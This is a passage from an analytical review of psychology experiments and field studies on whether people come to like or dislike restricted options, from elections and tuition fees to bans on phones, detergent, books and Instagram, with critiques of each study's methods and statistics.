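Reactance also predicts an effect in the wrong direction. If people wanted a candidate more because he seemed less likely to win, Democrats should have rated Gore higher when he was behind.

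The forecast did, however, carry some information about the candidates, since an eight-point lead could be a sign of quality, as other students' appetite for the cookies was. Kay and colleagues reply that bandwagon reasoning should most influence people without a party, who have the least invested in the result, and those people's views didn't change. I find that reply fairly good but not decisive, because the nonpartisans may have differed from the others in many ways, and some may have wanted a third candidate.

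### Tuition fees

Earlier researchers had mostly failed to find sweet lemons. Kay and colleagues suspected that the outcomes in those studies, such as more expensive tickets for sports events, didn't matter enough, so their second experiment varied the stakes.

In a classroom, 203 Stanford students each read one of twelve versions of an estimate attributed to the university's trustees. Each version gave a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of either an increase or a decrease in tuition fees over the next three years, and the change was either small or very large. The students then rated anonymously, from 1 to 15, how desirable the change would be for them.

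Students rated a large increase as less bad when they were told it was more likely, and a large decrease as less good when they were told it was less likely. Both trends were statistically significant (*p* of about .001 or lower). There was no such trend for small changes. The students always preferred paying less, even when told that a large increase had an 80% chance of happening.

The estimate came from the trustees, so it contained no information about what other students thought, but it did refer to national trends and Stanford's economic situation. A student who reads that a large increase is 80% likely may infer that the university badly needs the money, and she has more reason to favor an increase if it keeps her department open. This possibility, which Kay and colleagues don't discuss, would also explain why the small changes had no effect, since a small increase wouldn't solve a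 university's financial problems and would cost a student little.

The percentages also only partly determined how likely students thought the change was. The researchers showed the same estimates to another 183 students, who rated how likely the change seemed on a nine-point scale. The averages were 4.26 for the 20% version, 4.63 for 50% and 6.00 for 80%, so students barely distinguished 20% from 50%. They also thought increases were much more likely than decreases, whatever the trustees said (6.24 against 3.64). Students who read that a large decrease was 80% likely probably still didn't expect it.

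### Caring less about the whole thing

People can also cope with a bad result by deciding that it doesn't matter much. PsyPost's *Voters rewrite past election predictions to protect their political identities* describes research in which voters whose candidate lost tended to reduce the importance they gave to the election.

Playing down the importance of the outcome could produce Kay and colleagues' results without anybody coming to like the opponent. Suppose that a Republican rates Bush 8 and Gore 2. She reads that Gore will win and tells herself that presidents don't change much, so both ratings move a third of the way towards the middle of the scale, to 7 and 3. Gore's higher rating looks like sweet lemons, and Bush's lower rating looks like sour grapes. A nonpartisan who rated both men 5 has no strong feelings to tone down, so his ratings stay the same. The same reasoning would also explain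 the tuition fee results, since only the large changes were worth playing down.

Asking about a third candidate would help to separate the two explanations, as with the third holiday cottage. Say the Republican rated this candidate 2.5, just above Gore. If she merely cares less about the election, his rating moves to about 3.3 and he stays ahead of Gore. If she has warmed to Gore in particular, Gore can overtake him. Kay and colleagues asked about only two candidates, and Republicans still rated Bush far above Gore overall, so their election study gives no evidence that anyone's order of preference changed.

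### Photographs and posters

The psychologists Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, ran something very like the office-chair test, with photographs.

They advertised a photography course at Harvard, and 64 students took part. Each student took twelve pictures that meant something to them, printed two in a darkroom with the experimenter's help, and rated how much they preferred one print to the other on a 17-point scale. The experimenter then asked for one of the prints, supposedly for files in England. The experimenter told some students that their choice was final because the print was being sent off straight away. Others were told that the print would stay in a drawer for a few days, and that the experimenter would phone before sending it to ask if they wanted to swap.

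Two days later, the students compared the prints again in a questionnaire. Those who couldn't swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than those who could (*p* = .03). Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict how they would feel after four days, and these students expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Only one student swapped, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. She was presumably among the least happy with her first choice, so leaving her out should have narrowed the gap between the groups.

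Gilbert and Ebert explain the gap with what Gilbert calls the psychological immune system, the ways people make the best of what happens to them. They argue that people first try to change a bad outcome and reinterpret it only when they can't. For example, a buyer who can still return a small sports car notices how cramped it is, while one who can't thinks it feels like a space capsule.

This explanation does not easily account for the last questionnaire, which students returned an average of eleven days after the darkroom session. By then the deadline for swapping had passed and everybody was stuck with their print. If being stuck makes people fonder of a print, the ratings of students who had been able to swap should have begun to rise toward those of the other students, but they hadn't changed. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that several days of looking for faults leave a lasting impression.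 That may be right, in which case the harm done by an open option can outlast the option, much as reactance sometimes outlasts a restriction.

The photography experiment has two other weaknesses. Students knew before choosing whether they could swap prints later, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully and liked their print better for that reason. Students also rated the two prints against each other on a single scale, so the ratings can't distinguish sweet lemons from sour grapes.

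A second experiment, with art posters, deals with both. Sixty students each ranked nine posters and then chose between their third and fourth choices to take home. The experimenter didn't tell them until after they had chosen whether they could exchange the poster within a month or had to keep it. About half of the students then wrote about the posters for fifteen minutes and ranked them again. The chosen poster moved up among those who had to keep it (*p* = .04) and stayed where it was among those who could exchange it. The difference between the groups was borderline significant (*p* = .05). The other students predicted their later rankings instead, and again they didn't foresee any difference.

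The rankings make this better evidence of sweet lemons than the photographs. A student who took her third-ranked poster already had it above the one she rejected. She could move it up only by placing it above one of her top two, which nobody had offered her, so going off the rejected poster isn't enough to explain the rise. Caring less about posters in general wouldn't explain it either, because that leaves the order as it was. (Twelve of the 29 students had, oddly, taken the poster they ranked fourth, and theirs could have risen just by changing places with the rejected one. When Gilbert and Ebert left such students out, the averages showed the same pattern or a stronger one, although with fewer people some of the tests became slightly weaker.)

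Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather join. About two thirds (66.3%) chose the version in which they could exchange the poster, even though that version had left participants less satisfied. 84.3% thought that the average student would choose it.

They weren't necessarily making a mistake. A poster may clash with the wallpaper, and then it helps to be able to return it. Gilbert and Ebert concede that changeable decisions are valuable when people don't know much about their options, and that some people enjoy having the choice for its own sake. They claim only that people see these advantages clearly and miss a drawback. For a poster, both the drawback and the chance of a dreadful error are small.

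### Has anyone repeated this?

The key comparisons in the two experiments involved 25 students with photographs and 29 with posters. With groups that small and *p*-values of .03 and .05, the results could easily have come out differently, so replication by other researchers is important.

*Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three further studies on why people are less satisfied with decisions they can reverse. After an irreversible decision, people thought more readily of the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one, whereas after a reversible decision they tended to think more readily of the chosen option's bad points and the rejected one's good points. In the Leiden Psychology Blog post *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, a researcher likewise says that several studies with colleagues found lower satisfaction after reversible decisions,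 though some of these may be the same experiments. A short search found no direct or preregistered replication of Gilbert and Ebert's work.

The 2013 results support the general finding but complicate its interpretation. If people who can change their minds become more critical of what they have, some of the gap between the groups comes from their liking it less, and not from people who are stuck with their choice liking it more. Only the second effect counts as sweet lemons. In the poster experiment, the gap did come from the second effect, since those who could exchange their posters ranked them about the same as before. A proper measurement would need an additional group that was told nothing about exchanges.

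### The day a change takes effect

In these experiments, participants were told how likely an outcome was or whether they could undo it. In three field studies published in 2018, the psychologist Kristin Laurin instead examined real changes that people already knew were coming, and tested whether their attitudes shifted when the changes happened.

The first concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 in the following week. The second group viewed the ban more positively. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, they found it less inconvenient and less of an infringement on people's rights.

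For the second study, Laurin recruited 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They all said how much of their smoking they did in such places. She then asked 127 of them again about their past smoking two days before the ban, and the other 121 two days after it. Those asked before the ban gave much the same answer as the first time, while those asked afterwards claimed to have smoked less in the forbidden places than they had originally said.

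In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump's first presidency three times, in early December 2016, in mid-January just before the inauguration, and within three days after it. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive after the inauguration as to become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought Trump performed badly at the inauguration. The shift seemed to depend on how real his presidency now felt to them.

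The timing rules out several explanations. Trump had won the election weeks before, and Laurin had told the smokers when their ban would start, so neither group changed its answers in response to news of what would happen. A few days is also too short for most people to get used to a ban or for a president to achieve much. Laurin's results also add to those of Kay and colleagues. If ratings only followed likelihood, they should have stopped changing once the outcome was certain, but they apparently changed again when it took effect.

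However, people can discover within a few days that a ban is less annoying than they feared. Someone who dreaded going without bottled water may have taken a flask out on the first morning and found it no trouble. Laurin tried to rule this out in the Trump study by asking people whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of him, and the shift appeared among those who said no. That helps, but people often don't know what has changed their minds, and the inauguration could have influenced them because the ceremony is designed to make a president look presidential.

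A comparison group would have made the results more convincing. The inauguration study could not have had one, because Trump became president of all Americans at the same moment. The smoking ban study could have included smokers in another province, asked the same questions on the same days. The problem in San Francisco is that different people answered before and after the ban. Laurin recruited them through Facebook advertisements, and opponents may have been keener to reply while the ban was still a day away.

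The size of the shift in opinions of Trump is also unclear. If 20% of people became more positive, 10% became more negative and 70% stayed the same, people would be twice as likely to move up as down, though most wouldn't have moved. The ratio would also be the same whether their ratings rose by a tenth of a point or by three points. Laurin expects polls taken before a new policy to overestimate the opposition it will meet. That may be true, but a government couldn't use this ratio to estimate by how much.

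The Ontario study is the most carefully designed of the three, because the two groups answered the same question only four days apart. But it measured memory, not liking. A smoker who decides that he never smoked much on patios has persuaded himself that the ban deprives him of little, but he has not come to prefer smoke-free patios. He is more like La Fontaine's fox, who was mistaken about the grapes, than like the shopper who develops a taste for lemons. Or he may just be reluctant to admit to something that was legal when he did it but is illegal now.

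### What people say and what they would choose

That doubt about the smokers applies to every rating in these studies. A Republican at an airport who gives Gore a 4 instead of a 3 may like the prospect better, or she may want to seem a good loser to the researcher. The tuition experiment reduces this worry because the students answered anonymously in a large class. Even in private, though, a person can call a fee increase tolerable to convince herself, and still sign a petition against it the next day.

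Choices would be stronger evidence of liking than ratings. Gilbert and Ebert could have surprised the students who had to keep their posters by offering them, in exchange, the poster they had originally ranked second. A student who had really come to like her own poster better would refuse. Students who could swap their photographs almost never did, but that is weak evidence about those who couldn't.

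The studies also don't show how long the effect lasts. Kay and colleagues asked for ratings as soon as people had read the forecast, the poster experiment ended after about 15 minutes, and Laurin's last survey came within three days of the inauguration. Only the photograph study had a longer follow-up, of about eleven days. But a longer gap would also give learning and habit time to affect the results. If an Ontario smoker is happy with the ban a year later, he may have rationalized it, or he may have got used to going to the car park to smoke.

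## Experiments on when people want the barred option more and when less

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) uses a hypothetical National Hockey League ban on fighting to show that psychologists had made two contradictory predictions for decades. Research on reactance predicts that players will resent the ban and value fighting more than before, while research on rationalization predicts that they will accept the ban and decide that fighting never mattered much.

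Laurin and colleagues propose that people's reaction depends on whether a restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. A law that permanently bans all elderly people from driving is absolute. It isn't absolute if it exempts some drivers, still needs approval, is hard to enforce or might be overturned by its opponents. They expected people to rationalize absolute restrictions and to react against all others.

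Earlier research partly fits this idea. Someone denied a record in an experiment can still buy it in a shop, and someone who reads a bossy health leaflet can ignore it. Most studies of rationalization, by contrast, looked at things that had already happened or definitely would. The election study from 2000 doesn't fit, because Republicans warmed to Gore while he could still lose.

### Speed limits and phones at the wheel

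In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read online that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. The control group read nothing else. The other students also read that their government had decided to lower the limits. Some were told that the law would definitely take effect, and the rest that it would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students rated on seven-point scales how much they would support the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them. Laurin and colleagues combined the two ratings into one score.

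The article shows the group averages only in a bar chart, but it gives the differences from the control group as standardised coefficients (β). A positive β means a more favourable view of the lower limits.

| Compared with the control group | All students | Students who drove often |
|---|---|---|
| The law was certain | β = 0.26 (*p* = .04) | β = 0.41 (*p* = .02) |
| The law still needed a vote | β = −0.18 (*p* = .06) | β = −0.40 (*p* = .02) |

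If the three groups were about the same size, a β of 0.26 corresponds to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, and a β of 0.41 to a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction.

This experiment measured what students thought of the restriction, not how much they wanted to drive fast. The second experiment came closer to testing for sour grapes and forbidden fruit, because it asked 258 American adults how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. Everyone read about the dangers of phone use while driving. Some then read that the government would definitely ban it, and others read that there was either a quite small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote the ban down. A control group read nothing about a ban. In each group, half the people read about the United States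 and half about India.

Among people who read about the United States, those who read that the ban was certain valued using a phone less than the control group did, and those who read that it was uncertain valued it more. Ratings did not differ significantly between a small chance of escape and a reasonable one. The ratings of people who read about India did not differ significantly between the four versions.

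However, the published *p*-values for the comparisons between two groups look too small. Calculating *p* from the test statistic *F* requires a number called the degrees of freedom, which is three when comparing four groups but one when comparing two. Laurin and colleagues used three throughout. The last column below gives the *p*-values recalculated with one.

| Comparison | Value placed on using a phone | *F* | Published *p* | *p* with one degree of freedom |
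|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ban or no ban (US) | Lower with the ban | 3.55 | .02 | .06 |
| Very likely ban or no ban (US) | Higher with the ban | 2.77 | .04 | .10 |
| Somewhat likely ban or no ban (US) | Higher with the ban | 5.46 | .001 | .02 |
| Certain ban in the US or India | Lower for the US | 10.92 | < .001 | .001 |
| Very likely ban in the US or India | Higher for the US | 4.45 | .005 | .04 |
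| Somewhat likely ban in the US or India | Higher for the US | 4.62 | .004 | .03 |

The *F* values themselves are probably right, because with one degree of freedom they agree closely with the overall test across the four American groups (*F* = 7.26). That test does have three degrees of freedom, and it remains highly significant. So there is good evidence that people reacted differently to certain and uncertain bans, but weaker evidence that each reaction differs from how people feel when they expect no ban.

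### Why would certainty matter?

In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin reasons that fighting a restriction nobody can change wastes effort, so people are better off giving up. If they have a chance of beating it, wanting the barred option more will motivate them to fight. She applies this to unrequited love, where a suitor becomes keener if a rejection leaves some hope, but may decide he didn't like her that much anyway if it is final.

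This account fits the experiments only loosely. The students had no vote on the speed limit, so wanting to drive faster could at most have led them to write to an official. The account also doesn't explain why people who give up would come to see the restriction as good. They might just feel defeated, which *Don't Tread on Me* describes as a possible outcome of repeatedly failing to recover a freedom. Defeat alone wouldn't explain why students told that the speed limit was certain supported it more than the control group did.

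People may also have inferred from the wording how sensible the law was. A law that is certain to pass has apparently met no opposition, which suggests that it is sensible, while one that officials might vote down seems more doubtful. Laurin and colleagues included India to rule this out, because a ban that is certain to pass there has met just as little opposition as one in the United States. They also point out that such inferences wouldn't explain why only frequent drivers reacted to the speed limit. These are good arguments, but an American may well think that Indian officials know about Indian roads and that their decision is little evidence of whether she needs her phone while driving in the United States.

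An older theory, also from Jack Brehm, makes a similar prediction without mentioning freedom. In *Perceived difficulty, energization, and the magnitude of goal valence*, Brehm, Wright and colleagues (1983) argue that people mobilise energy for a goal only when they need it and can use it, and that the goal seems more attractive when they have mobilised energy for it. A difficult goal should therefore appeal more than an easy or impossible one, and four experiments supported this. The effect disappeared once people had finished what they had to do to reach the goal.

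For a law-abiding driver, using a phone is easy while it is legal, harder when a ban might come and impossible when a ban is certain. Brehm's theory can explain why an uncertain ban makes phone use more attractive. But it doesn't explain why a certain ban would make phone use less attractive than no ban, since easy and impossible goals both need little energy. The corrected *p*-value for that comparison is .06, so the phone experiment can't show whether people rationalize a certain ban or merely lose the extra desire that an uncertain one arouses. The support for the speed limit that was certain to take effect suggests some rationalization.

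The election and tuition fee studies present a bigger problem for Laurin's account. All the outcomes in them were uncertain, yet people minded unwelcome ones less as they became more likely. Both sets of results could be right if hearing about a possible restriction first makes people dislike it, and the dislike then fades as the restriction becomes more likely. The earlier studies couldn't have detected this initial dislike because every group heard something about the outcome. But if this explanation were right, the very likely phone ban should have aroused less resistance than the somewhat likely one, and the difference was not significant.

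Schumpe and Leander cite the 2012 study as showing that people resist a restriction more just before it takes effect than afterwards. The experiments didn't test this, because every ban in them was still to come. They also varied only how certain the ban was, so it is only a prediction that people would react the same way to a ban with exemptions or one that ends after a year. The effect of an absolute restriction that people find abhorrent is also only predicted. Laurin and colleagues doubt, for example, that Americans would rationalize a sudden announcement that the state will arrange all marriages.

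The same team later reported in *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they were busy with another task. If so, people who read carefully about a ban in an experiment may show more reactance than people who half-hear about the same ban on the radio.

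### A toy and two threats

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) varied how severely an adult threatened children and found that the children could come to like a forbidden toy either more or less.

The children were 22 preschoolers aged about four, and the experimenter had spent several weeks playing with them beforehand. He showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a steam shovel, and ranked them by asking which of each possible pair the child would rather play with. He put the child's second favourite on a table and said he had to go out for a few minutes, and the child could play with anything except that toy. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and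 would think the child was just a baby.

He then watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. No child played with the forbidden toy, although one or two touched it. Afterwards he let the child play briefly with all five toys and asked for a new ranking. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart and in random order.

| | Forbidden toy moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down |
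|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, experimenter took the toy away (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The difference between the effects of the two threats was statistically significant (*p* < .003). Aronson and Carlsmith explain it with the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and try to reduce the conflict. A child who has left an attractive toy alone needs a reason for doing so. The severe threat was reason enough, but the mild one wasn't, so a child who got the mild threat found another reason by deciding that the toy wasn't much fun.

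The toy rose in the children's rankings after the severe threat, in line with the proverb about forbidden fruit, but the threat itself seems not to have caused the rise. Aronson and Carlsmith suspected another cause, such as the attention the experimenter drew to the toy or the children's growing boredom with the other four. They therefore ran a third version with half the children, in which the experimenter said nothing about the toy and simply took it with him. The toy moved up for 64% of these children, the same proportion as after the severe threat. The mild threat must therefore have lowered the toy's appeal by enough to outweigh a general tendency for it to rise.

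The rise is still unexplained. Chance probably doesn't explain it, because a toy in second place can move up only one place but down three, so a child who answered carelessly would be more likely to move it down. Boredom, attention or reactance could each explain it. Reactance is possible because a child loses an option when someone takes their second-favourite toy out of the room. A group that could play with all five toys throughout would have been a better baseline.

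The researchers also looked for lasting effects in the rankings that children gave at the start of their second session. Of the 11 children who had received the mild threat 45 days earlier, five now ranked the toy lower than before and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had received the severe threat, two ranked it lower and three higher. The difference is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant.

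### Do certainty and severity predict the same thing?

The children wanted the toy more after the severe threat and less after the mild one, which is the opposite of what Laurin's account predicts. On that account, the severe threat should have reduced their interest because it sounds more final, and the mild threat should have increased it because they could have defied it with little consequence.

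The two accounts don't conflict, because the severity of the penalty for breaking a restriction is different from the certainty that the restriction will take effect. Dissonance also requires people to do something they need to justify. The children had to avoid playing with a toy for ten minutes, whereas the American drivers only had to read about a law. If the mild threat had been too weak to stop a child from playing with the toy, she would have had no restraint to justify and no reason to like the toy less.

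Pavey and colleagues (2021) suggest that messages telling people not to do something seem more obligatory than messages telling them to do something, and produce more reactance. A poster that orders people not to drink sounds absolute, but anyone who reads it can still go to the pub. On Laurin's account, the poster would arouse resistance because it restricts people so little.

An experiment could separate these factors by telling smokers that a patio smoking ban is either certain or still needs a vote, and that the fine is either small or large. Laurin's account predicts that certainty will matter even before the ban begins. Dissonance theory predicts that the size of the fine will matter only after the ban begins, among smokers who have obeyed it. Without such results, nobody can say how people react in the common case where a ban is certain to take effect and carries a heavy penalty.

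### When nobody forbids anything

Sometimes the obstacle is a person's own ability. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied this in six experiments with 1,304 people in the United States and Norway (Pedersen, 2020, *Greener grass or sour grapes?*). In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and received a false result. Half were told that they were in the bottom 20%, and half that they were in the top 20%. They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would feel if they came in the top 10% on the real test (Scientific American, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*).

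Participants who thought they had done badly on the practice test expected less happiness from a top score than the others did. They were also more likely to say the test had little to do with who they were or how they would do in life. Later, all the participants received a top score, and those who had failed the practice test were as happy as the others and much happier than they had predicted. MyJoyOnline reports that students at a Norwegian university also expected less benefit from graduating with an A average when Sjåstad reminded them that their own average was low.

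This is close to La Fontaine's version of the fable, because the participants were wrong about how success, their equivalent of the grapes, would feel. It isn't clear that they wanted it any less. People with good practice scores may have expected too much, which could explain part of the difference between the groups, but not why those with bad scores were happier than they had predicted. The main exception was people with a strong desire to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

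The result doesn't fit neatly with either Laurin's or Brehm's idea. Someone who does badly in practice may still do well on the real test, so the goal was difficult but not out of reach, and it should have become more attractive. Perhaps people thought that going from the bottom fifth to the top tenth was practically impossible. Sjåstad instead thinks they were protecting their self-image, since playing down the test hurts less than admitting to being bad at it. People have no such failure to explain when someone else takes an option away.

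If that is right, failure should have a different effect when it reveals little about the person. In the Chinese preprint *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with a quiz they presented as fun. In one half, 350 people guessed weights, such as that of a whale, and in the other they guessed quantities, such as the number of leaves on a tree. They received a made-up score for each half. Those who were told they had done well on one half and badly on the other expected more happiness from a future success on the half they had failed. A second experiment, with 407 people, varied how threatening the test was. Failure made success seem less attractive when the threat was high, but there was only partial support for the opposite effect when the threat was low.

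The quiz result has a more ordinary explanation. Someone who has already scored well at guessing weights has little to gain from doing it again, whereas a good score on the other half would be new. It is reasonable to want a success one hasn't had yet, and its difficulty need not be the reason.

### Has anyone found the trigger?

The table lists the conditions that might determine how people react. The entry on the source of a restriction is based on research described earlier, in which personal orders aroused more reactance than impersonal obstacles.

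| Condition | Reaction it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction is certain | Rationalization, and perhaps sour grapes | Moderate: two experiments by one team, with a weak comparison to no restriction in the second |
| The restriction may still fail | Reactance and forbidden fruit | Moderate: the same two experiments, but the election and tuition studies point the other way |
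| A person imposes it, not circumstances | Reactance | Weak: the experiments in this section didn't vary the source alone |
| The threat is mild and people obey it | Sour grapes | Moderate for preschoolers: a clear result, but only 22 children |
| The threat is severe | The option becomes more attractive, but no more than if someone simply removes it | Weak: the same children, and no neutral baseline |
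| A person's own failure threatens their self-image | Sour grapes, at least in predicted happiness | Fairly strong: six experiments, with two preregistered replications |
| A person fails at something trivial | The goal seems more attractive | Weak: one preprint with an obvious alternative explanation |

Elster claimed that we generally can't tell in advance which of two opposite mechanisms a restriction will trigger. These experiments weaken that claim, since the researchers correctly predicted the direction of several average changes. But the resulting laws are weak, as Elster expected, and several can apply to the same case. For example, a student who fails an entrance exam that she may retake once can still get in, which should make her want admission more, but failing has also hurt her self-image, which should make her want it less.

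The laws are also little help in predicting how an individual will react. After the same mild threat from the same man, eight children liked the toy less, four liked it more and ten liked it as much as before, so all three outcomes that Elster allows for occurred under a single condition. The severe threat was more informative, because no child liked the toy less after it.

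## What happened when real bans took effect

Real bans remove things that people have used for years, which is hard to imitate in an experiment with a toy or a hypothetical speed limit. But researchers outside the laboratory mostly see what people buy, borrow or search for, and seldom ask how much they want it. Demand can rise after a ban for at least five reasons.

| Explanation | Why demand rises | What would point to it |
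|---|---|---|
| Reactance | People want the thing more because somebody has barred it | A rise among people who already knew the thing and have lost it |
| Publicity | News of the ban tells people that the thing exists | No rise for things that were already famous, and a rise even in places without the ban |
| Curiosity | People want to find out why somebody banned it | Interest that fades once they have tried it |
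| Stockpiling | People buy early what they won't be able to buy later | Sales that peak before the ban and then drop |
| Substitution | People turn to something that does the same job or gets them the barred thing | A rise for the other thing only |

Only reactance produces forbidden fruit. In the other cases, the ban changes what people know about the thing, when they buy it or how they get it, but they may like it no more than before. A smoker who stockpiles cigarettes a week before a tobacco ban doesn't enjoy smoking more than he did a month earlier. Habit can also be mistaken for forbidden fruit, because someone who goes to great lengths to keep using a banned thing may want it only as much as he always did.

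People often call any surge of interest after censorship a "Streisand effect". *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) traces the name to the singer Barbra Streisand, who drew attention to pictures of her Malibu home by trying to have them removed from the internet. The paper also mentions an article on a French online encyclopaedia that became the site's most viewed page after reports that an intelligence agency wanted part of it deleted. Most of those readers had presumably never heard of the article, so they can't have felt that they were losing it. Publicity and curiosity explain the case better than reactance.

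### Detergent in Miami

On 1 January 1972, Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of phosphate detergents to protect its water. Seven to nine weeks later, Mazis had interviewers question 76 women there and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. All were mothers from middle-income families who had mainly used phosphate brands over the previous six months. Each woman rated the phosphate detergent she had used most on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal, from 1 (poor) to 11 (absolutely perfect). The Miami women also rated the phosphate-free detergent they now used. The table gives averages over the seven qualities.

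| | Phosphate detergent | Phosphate-free detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa (45) | 8.03 | – |
| Miami, all (76) | 8.65 | – |
| Miami, kept their brand (23) | 8.66 | 7.91 |
| Miami, had to switch brands (44) | 8.64 | 6.95 |

The Miami women thought more highly of phosphate detergent than the Tampa women did (*p* < .05), as reactance theory predicts. Publicity and curiosity can't explain this, because everyone had been using the detergent for months. But nobody had asked the Miami women before the ban, so they may always have liked it more. Mazis also acknowledges a possible contrast effect, since the old detergent may look better in retrospect after some weeks with a weaker one.

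Mazis therefore relied more on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly introduced phosphate-free versions of all its brands, so its customers could keep buying the same brand. Customers of slower manufacturers had to switch. Mazis reasoned that the switchers had lost more freedom and should show more reactance. They valued phosphate detergent no more than the women who had kept their brand, but they rated phosphate-free detergent almost a full point lower. Among the switchers, 71% also thought phosphate-free detergent cost more to use, compared with 30% of those who had kept their brand.

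The gap in ratings between the banned detergent and the available one widened only because ratings of the available one fell, as with the holidaymaker who comes to resent the cottage she got. Mazis suggests that the women already liked phosphate detergent so much that their ratings had little room to rise. That isn't very convincing, since the average rating in Tampa was three points below the maximum.

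Even the switchers' dislike may not be reactance. Shoppers may think better of a detergent if they trust the brand, and only the women who kept their brand had one they trusted. Mazis found no significant differences between the ratings of the various phosphate-free brands, so it is unlikely that some washed better, but that doesn't rule out loyalty to a familiar brand.

The Miami women were also less inclined than the Tampa women to agree that the government should protect water from pollution and that the law should restrict phosphates. Laurin found the reverse in San Francisco, where residents viewed the bottled water ban more favourably once it had begun. Her account predicts the same for Miami, because the law there was certain and already in force. The results may differ because the Miami ban was easy to defy. Some households smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties, and others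 had stocked up before January. Mazis made no predictions about these people's attitudes, because they might have hoarded phosphates because they already liked them, not because of the ban.

### Banned library books

Since 2021, American school boards and public libraries have removed many books, often about race, gender or sexuality. Each removal applies to one school district or library, so most readers can still get the book elsewhere. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) tracked monthly loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. It compared banned books with 349 books on unrelated subjects that people had borrowed about as often. The comparison ran from four months before each banned book's first ban anywhere in the country to six months after it.

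Loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by 12% relative to the comparison books. The table breaks down the increase, with percentages calculated from the published coefficients where necessary.

| Books | Change in loans after the first ban |
|---|---|
| All 468 banned titles | +1.6% (borderline significant) |
| The 25 most banned | +12% |
| The other 443 | +1.1% (not significant) |
| *Among the 25 most banned:* | |
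| In states that had a ban | +12.5% |
| In states that had none | +11.2% |
| By authors with many earlier books | No significant change |
| By authors with few earlier books | +25% |
| Seldom seen on Twitter | No significant change |
| Often seen on Twitter | +25% |

Publicity fits these results far better than reactance does. Readers in states without a ban had lost nothing, yet they borrowed the books almost as eagerly as readers in states with one. Borrowing of books by established authors did not rise, although more people would have known they were free to read them, and reactance is supposed to begin with that knowledge. The other 443 titles were just as forbidden as the famous 25, but most were removed in batches of eight or more, so each got little attention. The attention did not come only from opponents of the bans. Republicans sent over 90% of the campaign emails that mentioned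 the subject in a sample from 245 political accounts.

When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treated each state's ban as a separate event, they estimated a rise of about 34%. This suggests a stronger response close to the ban, which could be a sign of reactance. But people who live nearby also hear more about the ban. Local news outlets were the first to report 137 of the 142 ban events, and local outlets within the state gave them more coverage than local outlets elsewhere. Some people may also have borrowed a book as a protest, without much wish to read it.

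Another difficulty is that popularity may have caused some of the bans. The 25 titles are the ones with the most bans by the middle of 2022, and a book that is becoming popular may attract more complaints. Neither loans nor tweets about the books rose before the first ban, so popularity is unlikely to have caused the first bans, but it could still have caused the later ones that put a book among the top 25.

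To find out whether children were among the new readers, the researchers used Seattle Public Library records, which include borrowers' age groups. After bans began elsewhere, children borrowed the banned titles about 19% more than comparison books. The increase came from children who had not borrowed anything about race or gender identity in the first half of 2021, so they seem to have just discovered the books. Seattle children could still borrow these titles freely, so their situation was quite unlike that of a child with a forbidden toy.

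The loan data are grouped by state, so they don't show what happened in the libraries that removed the books. A pupil there may have longed for a book, forgotten it or bought it online. This limits the study as evidence about counteradaptive preferences, because most of the people it observed were borrowing a book that other people couldn't.

### Instagram in China

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 public Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. In this sample, an average of 6,368 people a day posted before the block and 3,376 (53% as many) posted after it. Everyone who posted after the block must have been using some way around it.

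Hobbs and Roberts conclude that there was no Streisand effect, because the block brought in no new users. They propose a "gateway effect" instead. People who were used to looking at photographs every day found tools to get around the block, and those tools also opened sites that China had blocked for years. More people then joined Twitter and Facebook, and many read political pages on Wikipedia that they had shown no interest in before. On this account, habit drove them, and they didn't need to be angry about the block or want Instagram more than before.

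The fall in users doesn't show whether people wanted Instagram more, though. Users who gave up because access had become too much trouble may have wanted it more than before, like the boy whose parents hid the drum. The other half wanted Instagram enough to put up with the inconvenience, but that doesn't prove they wanted it more than before.

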